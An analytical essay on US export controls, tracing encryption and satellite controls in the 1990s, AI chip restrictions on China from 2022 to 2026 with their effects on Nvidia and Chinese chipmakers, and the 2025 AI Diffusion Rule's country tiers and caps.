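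Nobody produced a reliable figure for the total loss. One trade association cited a survey that found $160 million in known losses in 1993, while another estimated that $6 billion to $9 billion of annual revenue was at risk. The National Research Council committee could not estimate the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100. If a customer rejects an office program because its encryption is weak, the loss could be counted as the price of the whole program or only the value of the encryption. A foreign buyer who never invites an American company to bid may be avoiding the licence process, or may think American products are expensive.

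### The retreat from encryption controls

The committee recommended allowing exports of DES and relaxing the other controls gradually. The Clinton administration moved control of civilian encryption exports to the Commerce Department in late 1996, but pushed companies to build in key recovery, which let someone other than the user retrieve the key so that the authorities could read messages with legal permission. According to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*, companies could export 56-bit products without recovery only if they submitted a plan to develop products that had it. They could export products with recovery at any strength after one review.

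The condition damaged the reputation of American products. The 1998 advisory committee complained that foreign governments and security companies were telling customers that all American encryption had a back door for the US government. The claim was false, but American policy made it easy for customers to believe.

Pressure at home also grew. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* describes a series of First Amendment free-speech challenges in court and several bills in Congress. One of them, the PROTECT Act, would have given companies an immediate right to export strong encryption whenever an equally strong foreign product was available, its sponsor told a U.S. Senate hearing. Congress did not pass the bill, but in September 1999 the administration announced that it would largely drop the old limits.

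The new rule came into force on 14 January 2000. The *2001 Foreign Policy Report* from the Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS) describes the controls that remained: a review of each product before sale, reports after export, and the power to examine sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, armed forces and countries of concern. The government no longer tried to delay everyone's access to encryption, but it could still track what companies were selling.

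### Satellites on the munitions list

Controls on communications satellites moved in the opposite direction. In 1996 the government finished transferring control of commercial satellite exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. That year a Chinese Long March rocket failed while carrying Intelsat 708, a satellite built by the American company Loral. An insurance broker wanted an explanation before covering further launches, and engineers from Loral and another American satellite maker, Hughes, joined a committee that reviewed the Chinese investigation. No US officials took part. The Defense Department later concluded that the companies had provided a defence service without a licence and had probably helped China find the real fault. Because rockets and ballistic missiles have much in common, members of Congress feared that this help had improved Chinese missiles.

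In *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"*, a CSIS commentary, Hoffner (2020) points out that the violations mainly concerned the rocket, which the satellite's export licence did not cover. Many in Congress still blamed the looser satellite rules. The defence act for fiscal year 1999 put all satellites and their parts on the State Department's munitions list from 15 March 1999. It also removed the president's power to take them off the list, which Congress had not done for any other dual-use item.

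The change made sales slower and less predictable. The Commerce Department considered trade interests and worked to a 90-day timetable, while the State Department looked mainly at security and foreign policy and had no deadline, as the Arms Control Association's *Congress Returns Export Control Over Satellites to State Department* explained at the time. A company might need separate licences to share technical data, bid for a contract and ship the satellite, even if the customer was in Britain or Japan.

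Foreign satellite makers needed American permission to sell or re-export a finished satellite if it contained any American part on the munitions list. One German manufacturer faced this requirement because of a piece of plastic film, though the same film from a British supplier carried no such condition. By 2000 the manufacturer had told several American suppliers that it had instructions to find European parts.

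In 2002 the French company Alcatel Space began advertising satellites as "ITAR-free", meaning they contained no parts covered by American arms export rules. They appealed mainly because customers could launch them on cheap Chinese rockets or sell them to Chinese operators. American industry and officials made them the symbol of what was wrong with the rules. Robert Gates, then secretary of defense, complained in 2010 that European manufacturers were using the label to attract customers and scientists.

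The *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012) concluded that arms controls on commercial satellites did not protect national security, because buyers could get equivalent satellites elsewhere. The Departments of Defense and State, which wrote the assessment and were in charge of the policy, added that when foreign companies stopped buying American parts, the United States knew less about what other countries were building. They still wanted some controls, because a country with little experience in space could use commercial satellites for basic military communications, imaging or jamming. The departments proposed moving commercial satellites to the Commerce Department's list and keeping military satellites and the best imaging satellites under arms controls.

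Congress returned the decision to the president in the defence act for fiscal year 2013, and most commercial satellites moved back to the Commerce Department in 2014. Companies still could not send China a satellite with any American content, however minor.

### Did the controls cost the United States its market?

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007) has the most detailed official figures on American market share. It compares the years before the change with a transition period and with 2002 to 2006.

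| American share of the world market | Before 1999 | 1999–2001 | 2002–2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from making satellites (from 1996) | 63% | 52% | 42% |
| Commercial communications satellites launched (from 1994) | 84% | 79% | 65% |
| The same, geostationary orbit only (from 1994) | 72% | 66% | 62% |

All three measures fall, but the first falls twice as much as the last. Much of the difference comes from Iridium and Globalstar, American companies that launched large fleets of satellites into low orbits in the late 1990s. They bought mainly from American manufacturers, and both went bankrupt soon afterwards when the telecommunications boom collapsed. Losing this kind of customer reduced the American share of world demand as well as the total. In geostationary orbit, where a satellite stays above the same point on the equator, the American share fell by 10 percentage points.

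Delays between order and launch also complicate the comparison. Hoffner notes that statisticians record a satellite's revenue in the year of its launch, often at least three years after the order. Many of the satellites in the "before" figures were therefore ordered in the early 1990s, when the State Department still had control. The delay also makes the first alarming export figures hard to interpret. American satellite exports fell from $1.06 billion in 1998 to $637 million in 1999, but the new rules only began in March 1999. They could have held up some deliveries, but customers had ordered most of that year's satellites long before.

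Exchange rates probably also played a part. The euro fell from about $1.18 at its launch in January 1999 to about 83 cents in October 2000, which made European satellites cheaper for customers paying in dollars when they were ordering many of the satellites launched after 2002. By 2004 the euro was well above $1.20, and the exchange rate again favored American manufacturers.

Hoffner's strongest evidence is that the American share of revenue recovered while satellites were still on the munitions list. It was returning to its old level by 2009 and reached 69% in 2013. If the controls had destroyed the industry's position, this should not have happened. However, these revenues include satellites built for governments. The United States buys far more military and intelligence satellites than any other country, and it buys them from American companies, so a year with several expensive government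 launches raises the American share even if no foreign customer returns. The same problem affects the earlier decline, so revenue is a poor measure of how export rules affected either the decline or the recovery.

Surveys of companies link lost sales more directly to the controls. In the 2007 study, space companies reported losing $2.35 billion of foreign sales to ITAR between 2003 and 2006, which Hoffner puts at about 17% of their foreign sales and 1% of their total revenue. The State Department refused fewer than 1% of applications, and companies mostly blamed the wait for a decision. BIS's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014) found reported losses of between $988 million and $2 billion for 2009 to 2012. In it, 257 organisations said that the controls had encouraged foreign customers to avoid American parts or design them out. These are the companies' own explanations, and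 the companies wanted looser rules. Many also misunderstood the existing rules. One magnet manufacturer turned down a Canadian order because it could not work out whether it needed a licence.

Europe had its own reasons to build satellites, including jobs and military independence, and several governments preferred to buy from domestic companies. In the 2007 survey, companies named American export controls as the main barrier to foreign markets in 58% of answers and national buying preferences in 16%. The researchers recognised that those preferences may be partly a reaction to the controls.

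The effect is clearest in China. After 1999 no Chinese operator chose a satellite that was subject to American export rules, and Chinese operators bought European ones instead, according to an article in The Space Review. The article gives a larger fall in American market share, from 83% to 50%, but does not attribute all of it to the controls. According to the trade publication Satellite Today (2000), it might be impossible to say how much of the decline the controls had caused, though buyers clearly believed that American satellites were harder to get. The evidence supports a loss of satellite sales to China and of parts sales to European manufacturers, but not the claim that the controls alone reduced American companies' market share by a third, from 63% to 42%.

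### How quickly substitutes appeared

In the mid-1990s, a foreigner who wanted strong encryption could often get it the same day, because one copy of a program abroad could be duplicated any number of times. Programmers could also write their own from published algorithms, some of them foreign, such as the Swiss IDEA cipher with its 128-bit key. Most people, however, used whatever encryption came with their browser or office software, and foreign companies sold no equivalent products. The export controls therefore did little to stop determined users but delayed strong encryption for ordinary ones, probably by several years.

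Satellite substitutes took longer, even though Europe already had experienced manufacturers. The first Alcatel satellite sold as free of American parts went into orbit in April 2005, six years after the change in the law. But Hoffner reports that the best-selling model had contained American parts all along, because suppliers such as the New York company Aeroflex had not obtained the licences they needed. By 2013 the manufacturer, which had become part of Thales Alenia Space, had dropped the line.

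AI chips are more like satellites than encryption software, but they are harder to replace. When Alcatel began selling its "ITAR-free" satellites, the world launched only a few dozen commercial satellites a year, and a European company could fill some more orders with the factories and engineers it had. A country that wants to replace Nvidia needs hundreds of thousands or millions of chips. European satellite manufacturers could also buy the tools they needed, whereas American and allied governments restrict exports of the machines that Huawei's suppliers use. A substitute for AI chips should therefore take longer to reach the volume buyers want, although a government with enough money can have some chips of its own much sooner.

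Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them as easily as a 1990s encryption program. But running a large model for many users takes a lot of computing capacity, while an encryption program ran on any office computer. A skilled programmer also cannot reproduce a leading model from a published paper, because training it takes many chips. Buyers without those chips depend on a developer releasing the weights.

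Encryption software also stayed useful for a long time. Someone who obtained a good 128-bit program in 1996 had little reason to replace it for many years, so the NSA gained nothing by keeping later versions from that person. AI models, however, become outdated within months. A government that cannot stop the spread of last year's model may still gain something by restricting access to the next one, provided its own companies build it first.

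## AI chips for China, 2022 to 2026

The United States has changed its policy on selling AI chips to China almost every year since 2022. The Biden administration set limits and then tightened them. The Trump administration blocked one of Nvidia's weaker chips in April 2025, allowed it again that summer, and in December 2025 agreed to let Nvidia sell a chip more than six times as powerful. The Chinese government then told companies not to buy the more powerful chip. Chinese chipmakers grew quickly during these years. Some of that growth began before the controls, and it looks much smaller when measured in computing capacity than in market share, but critics of the controls often treat it as proof that the policy failed.

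### The thresholds and the chips Nvidia designed to pass them

BIS announced the first controls on 7 October 2022, covering advanced chips, computers containing them and the equipment for making them. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* lists weakening Chinese AI and supercomputing among their aims. A chip needed a licence if it had a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other processors at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100, then its most widely used AI chip, had a TPP of 4,992 and could exchange data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

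Training a large model takes thousands of processors that constantly exchange results, so slow links between them waste time. Nvidia cut the links on its A100 and H100 chips to 400 gigabytes a second, left their processing power almost unchanged, and sold them in China as the A800 and H800. DeepSeek reported training V3, the base for the model that surprised the industry in January 2025, on 2,048 H800s. DeepSeek did train V3 efficiently, but it used chips that Nvidia could legally sell in China until October 2023.

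In October 2023 BIS replaced the condition about links with one about "performance density", a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimetres. The change made it harder to get round the limit by combining many small chips. A chip now needed a licence if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. Companies had to notify BIS before selling chips in a lower tier, which began at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2.

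Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just outside both tiers. It has a TPP of 2,368 and an area of 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 2.9. On paper it has about 15% of the H100's processing power, but it has more memory and reads it faster. Memory speed often matters more than processor speed for inference, which is when a trained model answers users' questions. The BIS thresholds did not cover memory, so they understated the H20's capability for inference.

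| Nvidia chip | Approximate TPP | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | Blocked since October 2022 |
| A800 | 5,000, slower links | Legal until October 2023 |
| H800 | 15,800, slower links | Legal until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,400 | Legal until April 2025, licensed again from that summer |
| H200 | 15,800 | Case-by-case licences since January 2026 |

### The H20: a ban, then a share of the revenue

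On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 would need a licence, and a few days later it said the requirement would last indefinitely. Officials cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter, and it took a charge of about $4.5 billion for stock and orders it could no longer use.

In July, after lobbying by Jensen Huang, Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant licences. In August the administration said it would take 15% of the revenue from the sales. The legal basis was doubtful because Congress has barred BIS from charging fees for considering licence applications and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, defended the sales with an argument close to Huang's, saying the United States should sell China enough for its developers to get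 "addicted" to American technology.

Chinese officials discouraged the purchases almost immediately. At the end of July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in the H20, and officials then urged companies to avoid it. Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025, after selling roughly 90 times as much in the few weeks before the April ban.

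### The H200, and Beijing's refusal

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China and that the government would take 25%. BIS put the decision into a rule on 13 January 2026. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), the rule replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200 and comparable chips. The rule applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

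The conditions are meant to protect American buyers as well as national security. An exporter must show that American demand for the chip will be met and that the order will not take factory capacity from chips for American customers. For each product, the total computing power it ships to China may not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and the buyer must have procedures to keep out military users. Because the chips come from Taiwan and pass through the United States for testing, the government can collect its 25% as an import tariff, which avoids the constitutional ban on export taxes.

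The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, calculated in *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* that the maximum sales under these limits would give China at least 3.5 times the total processing power it was otherwise projected to have in 2026. About 280,000 H200s would give DeepSeek alone as much computing capacity as Colossus 2, xAI's giant data centre in Tennessee, had in March. IAPS also thought the condition about military users was unenforceable, because nobody can reliably check who uses the chips or for what.

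In January 2026, Beijing instructed agents to block H200 imports, according to Eye on China's *Where Are They Now*, and officials told companies not to buy the chips unless necessary. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* adds that the government was reportedly planning to cap the number of advanced AI chips that Chinese companies may import. The exception for necessary purchases leaves officials room to allow some imports.

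### The position in December 2026

Nvidia earned about $17 billion in China in the financial year that ended in January 2025. Its forecast for the quarter ending in January 2027 assumes no revenue from data-centre processors there, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Other customers have more than replaced that income. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter ending on 25 October 2026, about double the year before.

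Congress had left most decisions about chip exports to the president. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, persuaded lawmakers to drop the Gain AI Act from the annual defence bill. The act would have made chipmakers serve American customers first. Nvidia had much less influence a year later. Huang resigned in November 2026 at the board's request, after reports of an affair with an executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American computing capacity to Chinese customers (Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*). Nvidia has since rehired him. American officials accuse the Megaspeed executive of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

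In early December senators questioned Huang on whether he had knowingly helped chips reach China, and he denied sharing sensitive information. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) credits the affair with winning over lawmakers to three bills that had been in preparation for months. The final House text of the defence bill, published on 8 December, includes all three:

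- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months and give Congress power over advanced chip exports.
- The Chip Security Act would make companies track their chips after export, to catch smuggling.
- The MATCH Act would press allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

Full Blackwell chips already exceed the limits for case-by-case review, so the first bill would mainly take away the president's freedom to approve them. It would not stop H200 sales, which the United States would still license case by case (Faisal 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The tracking requirement addresses a weakness in the current system. According to the Asia Society reply to Triolo, which cites a $2.5 billion smuggling indictment involving the server maker Supermicro, relabelling shipments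 in a rented warehouse was enough to defeat a system that relies on paper declarations.

The MATCH Act could matter most, because it concerns the machines that Chinese factories lack. Chris McGuire told Reuters that Congress had softened the original version, but that the act would still ban American technology in several critical tools that foreign companies can currently sell to China (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The bill would also require a licence for remote access to AI chips. The House had not voted by 8 December. Beijing had objected in July, when lawmakers first moved to add the three measures, calling them a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

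### Evidence that the controls helped Chinese industry

For decades the Chinese government pressed companies to buy Chinese chips and machines, with disappointing results, because the foreign ones were better. CSIS's localization study argues that the export controls succeeded where this pressure failed, because Chinese companies now fear losing access to foreign products.

Despite years of subsidies, Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment had only about 10–15% of their home market before the controls. Their share rose to 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025, above the government's target of 30%. In etching and thin-film deposition, it reached 40%. American equipment makers told CSIS that their sales to China were still rising in many cases, but much more slowly than they would have if Chinese factories weren't trying to replace American equipment.

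These gains mostly concern older kinds of chip, for which Chinese machines were closest to good enough. Naura, a Chinese toolmaker, reportedly supplies 60% of the oxidation and diffusion furnaces for SMIC's 28-nanometre production, a process several generations behind the one for AI chips. Former ASML engineers in Shenzhen have also reportedly used some second-hand components to build a prototype of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machine that only ASML sells, but a prototype is still far from a machine that a factory can run all day. Joanne Chiang, an analyst at the market research firm TrendForce, told Electronics360 to expect steady improvement in Chinese manufacturing over five years instead of a sudden jump to the newest processes.

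TrendForce projects that Chinese companies will supply 50% of China's AI chip market in 2026. Alibaba has reportedly delivered more than 100,000 units of its Zhenwu 810E, which it compares to Nvidia's H20, and at least nine Chinese companies have shipped or taken orders for more than 10,000 AI chips each. But American rules, and now Chinese ones, exclude most of Nvidia's products from this market. If Nvidia sold nothing there and Huawei's output stayed the same, Huawei's share would rise even though China would add less computing capacity than before.

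State procurement also favors domestic chips. In 2024 the industry ministry reportedly told telecommunications operators to remove all foreign semiconductors from their networks by 2027. The order covers many ordinary chips that the United States has never restricted, so American controls on AI chips cannot be the only reason for it, although Beijing may fear that Washington will restrict those ordinary chips too.

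Software is another sign. In 2025 Huawei began releasing the source code of CANN, its equivalent of CUDA, so outside programmers could improve it. Tech Policy Press's *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* describes companies that once preferred American chips now designing products for Chinese ones, and notes that Huawei executives openly credit American policy with part of the change. DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*.

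Running a trained model for users (inference) is easier to move to a new chip than training. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, had persistent technical problems, and returned to Nvidia chips for training while keeping Huawei's for inference. A year of progress on inference is still significant because inference now uses a large part of the industry's computing capacity. That progress also makes the developers Huang wants to keep less dependent on CUDA.

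### How many chips, and at what cost

CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* presents export controls and building more American computing capacity as two halves of one strategy. On this view, success depends on the size of the gap between the two countries, so the strategy can succeed even if China's chip industry grows, as long as the American side grows faster.

By that measure, the controls look more effective. Huawei does not publish sales figures for its Ascend chips, so outsiders estimate them. McGuire, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, generously assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even then, its output falls from about 5% of Nvidia's computing power in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027, because Nvidia's grows faster. Feith cites lower estimates for 2026, in which Huawei makes the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000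 Nvidia B300s (a Blackwell model) and American companies make the equivalent of about 6.89 million. Huawei's output would then be 0.9% to 2.3% of the American total. McGuire and Feith both favour strict controls, and their estimates for 2026 differ by a factor of up to four. The conclusion would change only if Huawei were making many times more chips than either assumes.

The CSIS paper on DeepSeek and Huawei reported in 2025 that Taiwan's TSMC had made more than two million Ascend processors for buyers that turned out to be acting for Huawei. Growth in Ascend sales before 2026 therefore partly resulted from a failure to enforce export controls, and is a poor guide to what the Chinese chipmaker SMIC can make.

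According to the Asia Society reply, SMIC's 5-nanometre-class process also costs an estimated 40–50% more than TSMC's, and the share of its chips that work is reportedly about a third of TSMC's. If the extra cost applies to each wafer (the silicon disc from which chips are cut), a working chip from SMIC costs about 4.2 to 4.5 times as much as one from TSMC (1.4 × 3 to 1.5 × 3).

A government can pay that difference. Nvidia keeps about 75 cents of every dollar of revenue after production costs, so a rival with much higher costs could still match Nvidia's prices by giving up its own profit. The low yield is harder to overcome, because SMIC must process about three wafers to get as many working chips as TSMC gets from one, and its machines are scarce. Subsidies cannot relieve the machine shortage while the equipment controls hold. High-bandwidth memory, which the United States has restricted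 since December 2024, is also in short supply.

The effect is visible in data centres. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Horinger is one of the largest AI data centres in China, and Colossus 2 is the largest in the world. Epoch AI points out that Huawei's best chips are fewer than Nvidia's and do less calculation per unit of energy. The comparison between Horinger and Colossus 2 covers only the largest sites. China might spread its capacity more widely, although a few very large sites are more useful for training a leading model.

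American and Chinese AI models are much closer in performance than the two countries' hardware. Eye on China cites a Stanford report that put the difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7% in March 2026, down from more than 30 percentage points. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) judge China to be at parity in AI models with a group of advanced democracies centred on the G7, but consider that group dominant in semiconductors and cloud services. If China can match American models with a fraction of the chips, the controls have achieved less than the hardware figures suggest.

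One explanation is that Chinese developers have been using many more American chips than they own. Rhodium, a research firm, estimates that enforcing the rules on smuggling and remote access and withdrawing H200 licences would raise the ratio of American to Chinese computing capacity in 2027 from 6 to 12. If American capacity is about the same in both cases, about half of the capacity Chinese companies would otherwise have in 2027 comes from American chips that they smuggle, rent abroad or buy under licence. Closing these routes would test how much Chinese models depend on them. Unnamed sources told the press in November 2026 that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to Nvidia chips overseas. Moonshot has a reason to exaggerate the harm if it hopes to soften the rules, but if the estimate is right,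 the gap between American and Chinese models could widen again.

### What the statistical studies measured

In September 2026 several outlets reported that export controls had helped China remove the "chokepoints" in its supply chain. The story comes from a Morgan Stanley analysis of 229 companies that first sold shares on Shanghai's Star Market, a stock exchange for technology companies, between 2022 and 2026. The South China Morning Post reported the analysis, and TechRadar summarised it in *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'*. The share of newly listed companies working on technologies for which China depends on foreign suppliers rose from fewer than one in ten in 2022 to around one in five in 2026. Of the 21 such companies in 2026, 19 were closely tied to semiconductors. The share of companies that contribute to self-sufficiency in some way,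 a broader group, rose from 41% to 60%.

This design can show where investors' money went, but not that a chokepoint has disappeared, because a company that raises money to develop a lithography lens may fail. The analysis also has no comparison group, such as Chinese technology companies in fields that the United States did not restrict. Chinese regulators decide which companies may list, and in recent years they have favoured strategic technologies, so the trend may partly reflect their preferences. The count does not support TechRadar's further suggestion that China might no longer need American hardware if the restrictions ended overnight.

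Trade statistics are limited evidence about AI chips. The investment strategist Klement (2026), in *The impact of the US-China chip ban on third parties*, summarises a European Commission study by Bonnet and colleagues, which found that American chip exports to China fell by 22–36% while other countries stepped in as suppliers. China's share of the world semiconductor industry rose by 18% between 2017 and 2023. Klement concludes that the bans merely moved American companies' profits to other countries. That may well be true for equipment and ordinary chips. But TSMC makes Nvidia's AI chips in Taiwan, and chips shipped from there to China do not appear in American export statistics. The world share covers all chips, including the cheap ones in cars and washing machines, and most of the period came before the October 2022 controls.

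CSIS also says that China's output of integrated circuits fell by 9.8% in 2022 "following the imposition of export controls", but the controls began in October of that year, so they cannot explain most of the fall. Lockdowns and weak demand for phones and computers are more likely causes.

The best evidence about the cost to American companies comes from *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and elsewhere. It uses supply-chain records to compare American companies that sold to Chinese customers placed under US export controls with similar companies that had no such customers, before and after the controls. Affected suppliers ended relationships with the targeted Chinese companies and also with Chinese companies that the government had not targeted. They did not replace them with customers at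 home or in friendly countries. Their shares lost about 2.5% around the announcements, or $130 billion in total, and their bank borrowing, profits and employment also fell.

The comparison with similar companies makes this evidence much stronger than a simple before-and-after count, and it directly supports the claim that controls cost suppliers money beyond the sales they forbid. The evidence is less applicable to Nvidia because the study covers listings of individual Chinese companies over more than a decade, and the average supplier could not replace lost sales as easily as Nvidia has.

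A survey by the US-China Business Council suggests that licensing delays are now costly. *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (2026), an essay in Foreign Policy In Focus, reports that 82% of the council's members with delayed licence applications said a Chinese or other non-American supplier was ready to take the order. The council represents companies that sell to China, and its survey covers industrial goods as well as technology. The council asked sellers whether a rival product existed, so the survey does not show whether buyers considered that product as good as the American one. Still, BIS would have asked a similar question under its old foreign availability procedure, and for many of these products the answer seems to be yes.

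### What China would have bought and built without controls

Every claim about the controls' effect depends on what China would be like today without them. Nobody can observe that, but some of its features are fairly clear.

Without the export controls, China would have bought many more American chips. Before the October 2023 tightening, Nvidia said that China and the other affected countries accounted for about 20–25% of its data-centre revenue. That share of the $107.6 billion that Nvidia's data-centre business earned in the quarter to October 2026 would be $22 billion to $27 billion. This estimate is probably too high, because American companies' spending has grown much faster than anyone else's. But even a 10% share of the 6.89 million B300-equivalents in Feith's figures would have given China about 690,000 of them in 2026, four to eleven times his estimates of Huawei's production.

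China would also have had a chip industry without the controls, since the state was already paying for one. Huawei launched its first Ascend processor for training AI in 2019, three years before the AI chip controls. In July 2022 the analysis firm TechInsights found a 7-nanometre SMIC chip in a bitcoin-mining machine that had apparently been on sale for a year. SMIC had therefore developed the basic 7-nanometre process before the October 2022 controls. Klement and others nevertheless cite the 7-nanometre processor in Huawei's August 2023 phone as evidence that those controls had failed or backfired.

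In 2020 the United States stopped TSMC from making Huawei's chips, and Huawei turned to SMIC. Without that decision, SMIC would not have had its most demanding customer and might have improved more slowly. Huawei would still have had access to TSMC, the world's best chipmaker, and its Ascend chips would probably be better and far more plentiful. Huawei reportedly obtained two million processors from TSMC through intermediaries, which suggests it would have chosen TSMC over SMIC. Overall, controls seem to have helped Chinese chip manufacturing and hurt Chinese chip design.

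For comparison, CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* considers solar panels and electric cars, two industries without export controls in which Western companies sold and invested freely in China. Tesla helped build a Chinese supply chain that now serves its competitors, and most of its early Chinese employees reportedly work for Chinese rivals. CSIS does not argue that export controls would have prevented this, but the case supports Patel's point to Huang that open sales did not stop Chinese companies from overtaking Tesla.

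Chips are harder to copy than solar panels, and foreign chip companies held most of the Chinese market for decades despite heavy Chinese subsidies. CSIS's localization study puts public spending at about $150 billion since 2014. The target was 70% domestic supply by 2025, and China reached about 30%. This record suggests that without controls, Beijing would have kept spending and Chinese companies would have kept buying foreign products for as long as the government let them. So the controls probably did speed up substitution, most clearly in equipment, where substitution jumped after years of little progress. They also withheld much more computing capacity than the Chinese industry has so far been able to supply.

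### What Beijing's refusal implies

China's refusal of the H200 is the closest thing to an experiment in this period. From January 2026, Chinese companies could apply to buy the chip, which was better than any Huawei made in quantity, but their own government stopped them.

This weakens Huang's argument. If Beijing reserves the market for Huawei regardless, letting Nvidia sell in China neither keeps Chinese developers on its chips nor takes customers from Huawei. Huang could answer that three years of controls and a ban on the H20 had already led Beijing to distrust American supply. This is plausible, but it gives little reason to expect that loosening the rules further would restore that trust.

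The refusal is also awkward for supporters of controls, who cannot credit American policy with all of China's chip shortage now that part of it is Beijing's choice. If IAPS is right that full H200 sales would have more than tripled China's processing power, Beijing gave up a large short-term gain, which suggests that it believes domestic chips will be good enough before the American lead becomes decisive. McGuire's alternative explanation, that Beijing refuses chips as a bargaining tactic to get better ones, is somewhat less convincing after a year without purchases, though Beijing still makes an exception for necessary purchases. Chinese developers do not seem to share their government's confidence, since some still rent Nvidia chips in other countries. This gives Beijing the use of American hardware without having to depend on imports.

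Beijing now guarantees that Huawei has customers, so further American restrictions on chips can add few more. They should affect Chinese factories less than the 2022 restrictions did, but they would still reduce the computing capacity available to Chinese developers. Restrictions on equipment are different. *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner, 2026) argues that controls can delay China but cannot secure a lasting American lead, and the length of the delay depends mostly on how fast SMIC and its suppliers can expand.

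Rhodium estimates how many times larger the computing capacity installed in the United States will be than the capacity available to Chinese companies in 2030, under two US policy scenarios. In the looser scenario, the United States lets Chinese developers rent computing capacity through large American cloud companies. In the stricter one, it blocks smuggling and remote access and withdraws H200 licences.

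| American capacity as a multiple of Chinese capacity, 2030 | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Looser American policy | 5 | 3 |
| Stricter American policy | 17 | 5 |

In both columns the stricter policy leaves the United States further ahead. But suppose critics are entirely right that strictness moves China from slow growth to fast growth. The comparison is then between a looser policy with slow growth and a stricter policy with fast growth, and both give a ratio of 5. The stricter policy would still have given the United States a larger lead on the way, with a ratio of 12 in 2027 against a peak of 7 under the looser one. Under the stricter policy, however, much of China's capacity in 2030 would be its own chips, which no American rule could take away. Under the looser policy, Washington could still threaten to cut off the part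 that Chinese companies rent.

The critics' policy would mainly preserve that threat, which requires a Chinese government willing to stay dependent. Rhodium expects a muddled path between the two scenarios, in which fear of Chinese retaliation keeps Washington from fully enforcing the controls while Beijing continues to build its own industry.

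## The AI Diffusion Rule of 2025

The early controls on AI chips covered China and a few dozen countries from which chips might reach it. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS extended them to the whole world. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country and capped what most countries could receive. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally removed most of it in November 2026.

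### Who could buy freely and who could not

BIS let companies from 18 countries keep buying almost without restriction. The countries were Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and ten European Union members (Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden). BIS chose countries whose governments already tried to prevent leaks of controlled technology and whose companies it expected to use AI in ways that served American and allied interests. Buyers in these countries had to certify that they would not rent companies from outside the group enough computing capacity to train a leading model.

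The rule changed little for China, Russia, Iran and other places under an American arms embargo, for which BIS continued to presume that it would refuse a licence.

All other countries, about 120, fell into a middle group with capped supplies. It included India, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland, and the NATO allies Poland, Portugal, Greece and the Baltic states. Seventeen of the EU's 27 members were outside the favoured group. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* suggests that Washington wanted partners whose export enforcement resembled its own, which would explain why some loyal allies were left out.

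Some countries in the middle group stood to gain. Buyers in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia had already needed a licence for any purchase of these chips, and the new rule gave them easier ways to buy. Countries such as Poland stood to lose, because their companies had previously needed no licence.

### Poland's cap, worked through

BIS set each middle-group country's cap at 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP), its measure of computing power. The cap covered all chips installed under licence from 2025 to the end of 2027. BIS would presume approval of licence applications until a country reached its cap, and then refuse them.

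Nvidia's H100 has a TPP of about 15,830, so Poland could have licensed about 49,900 of them under its cap of 790 million TPP. CSIS puts the cost at roughly $1.25 billion. Newer chips are more powerful, so the same cap would have allowed fewer of them, about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200s or 13,200 of its GB300s.

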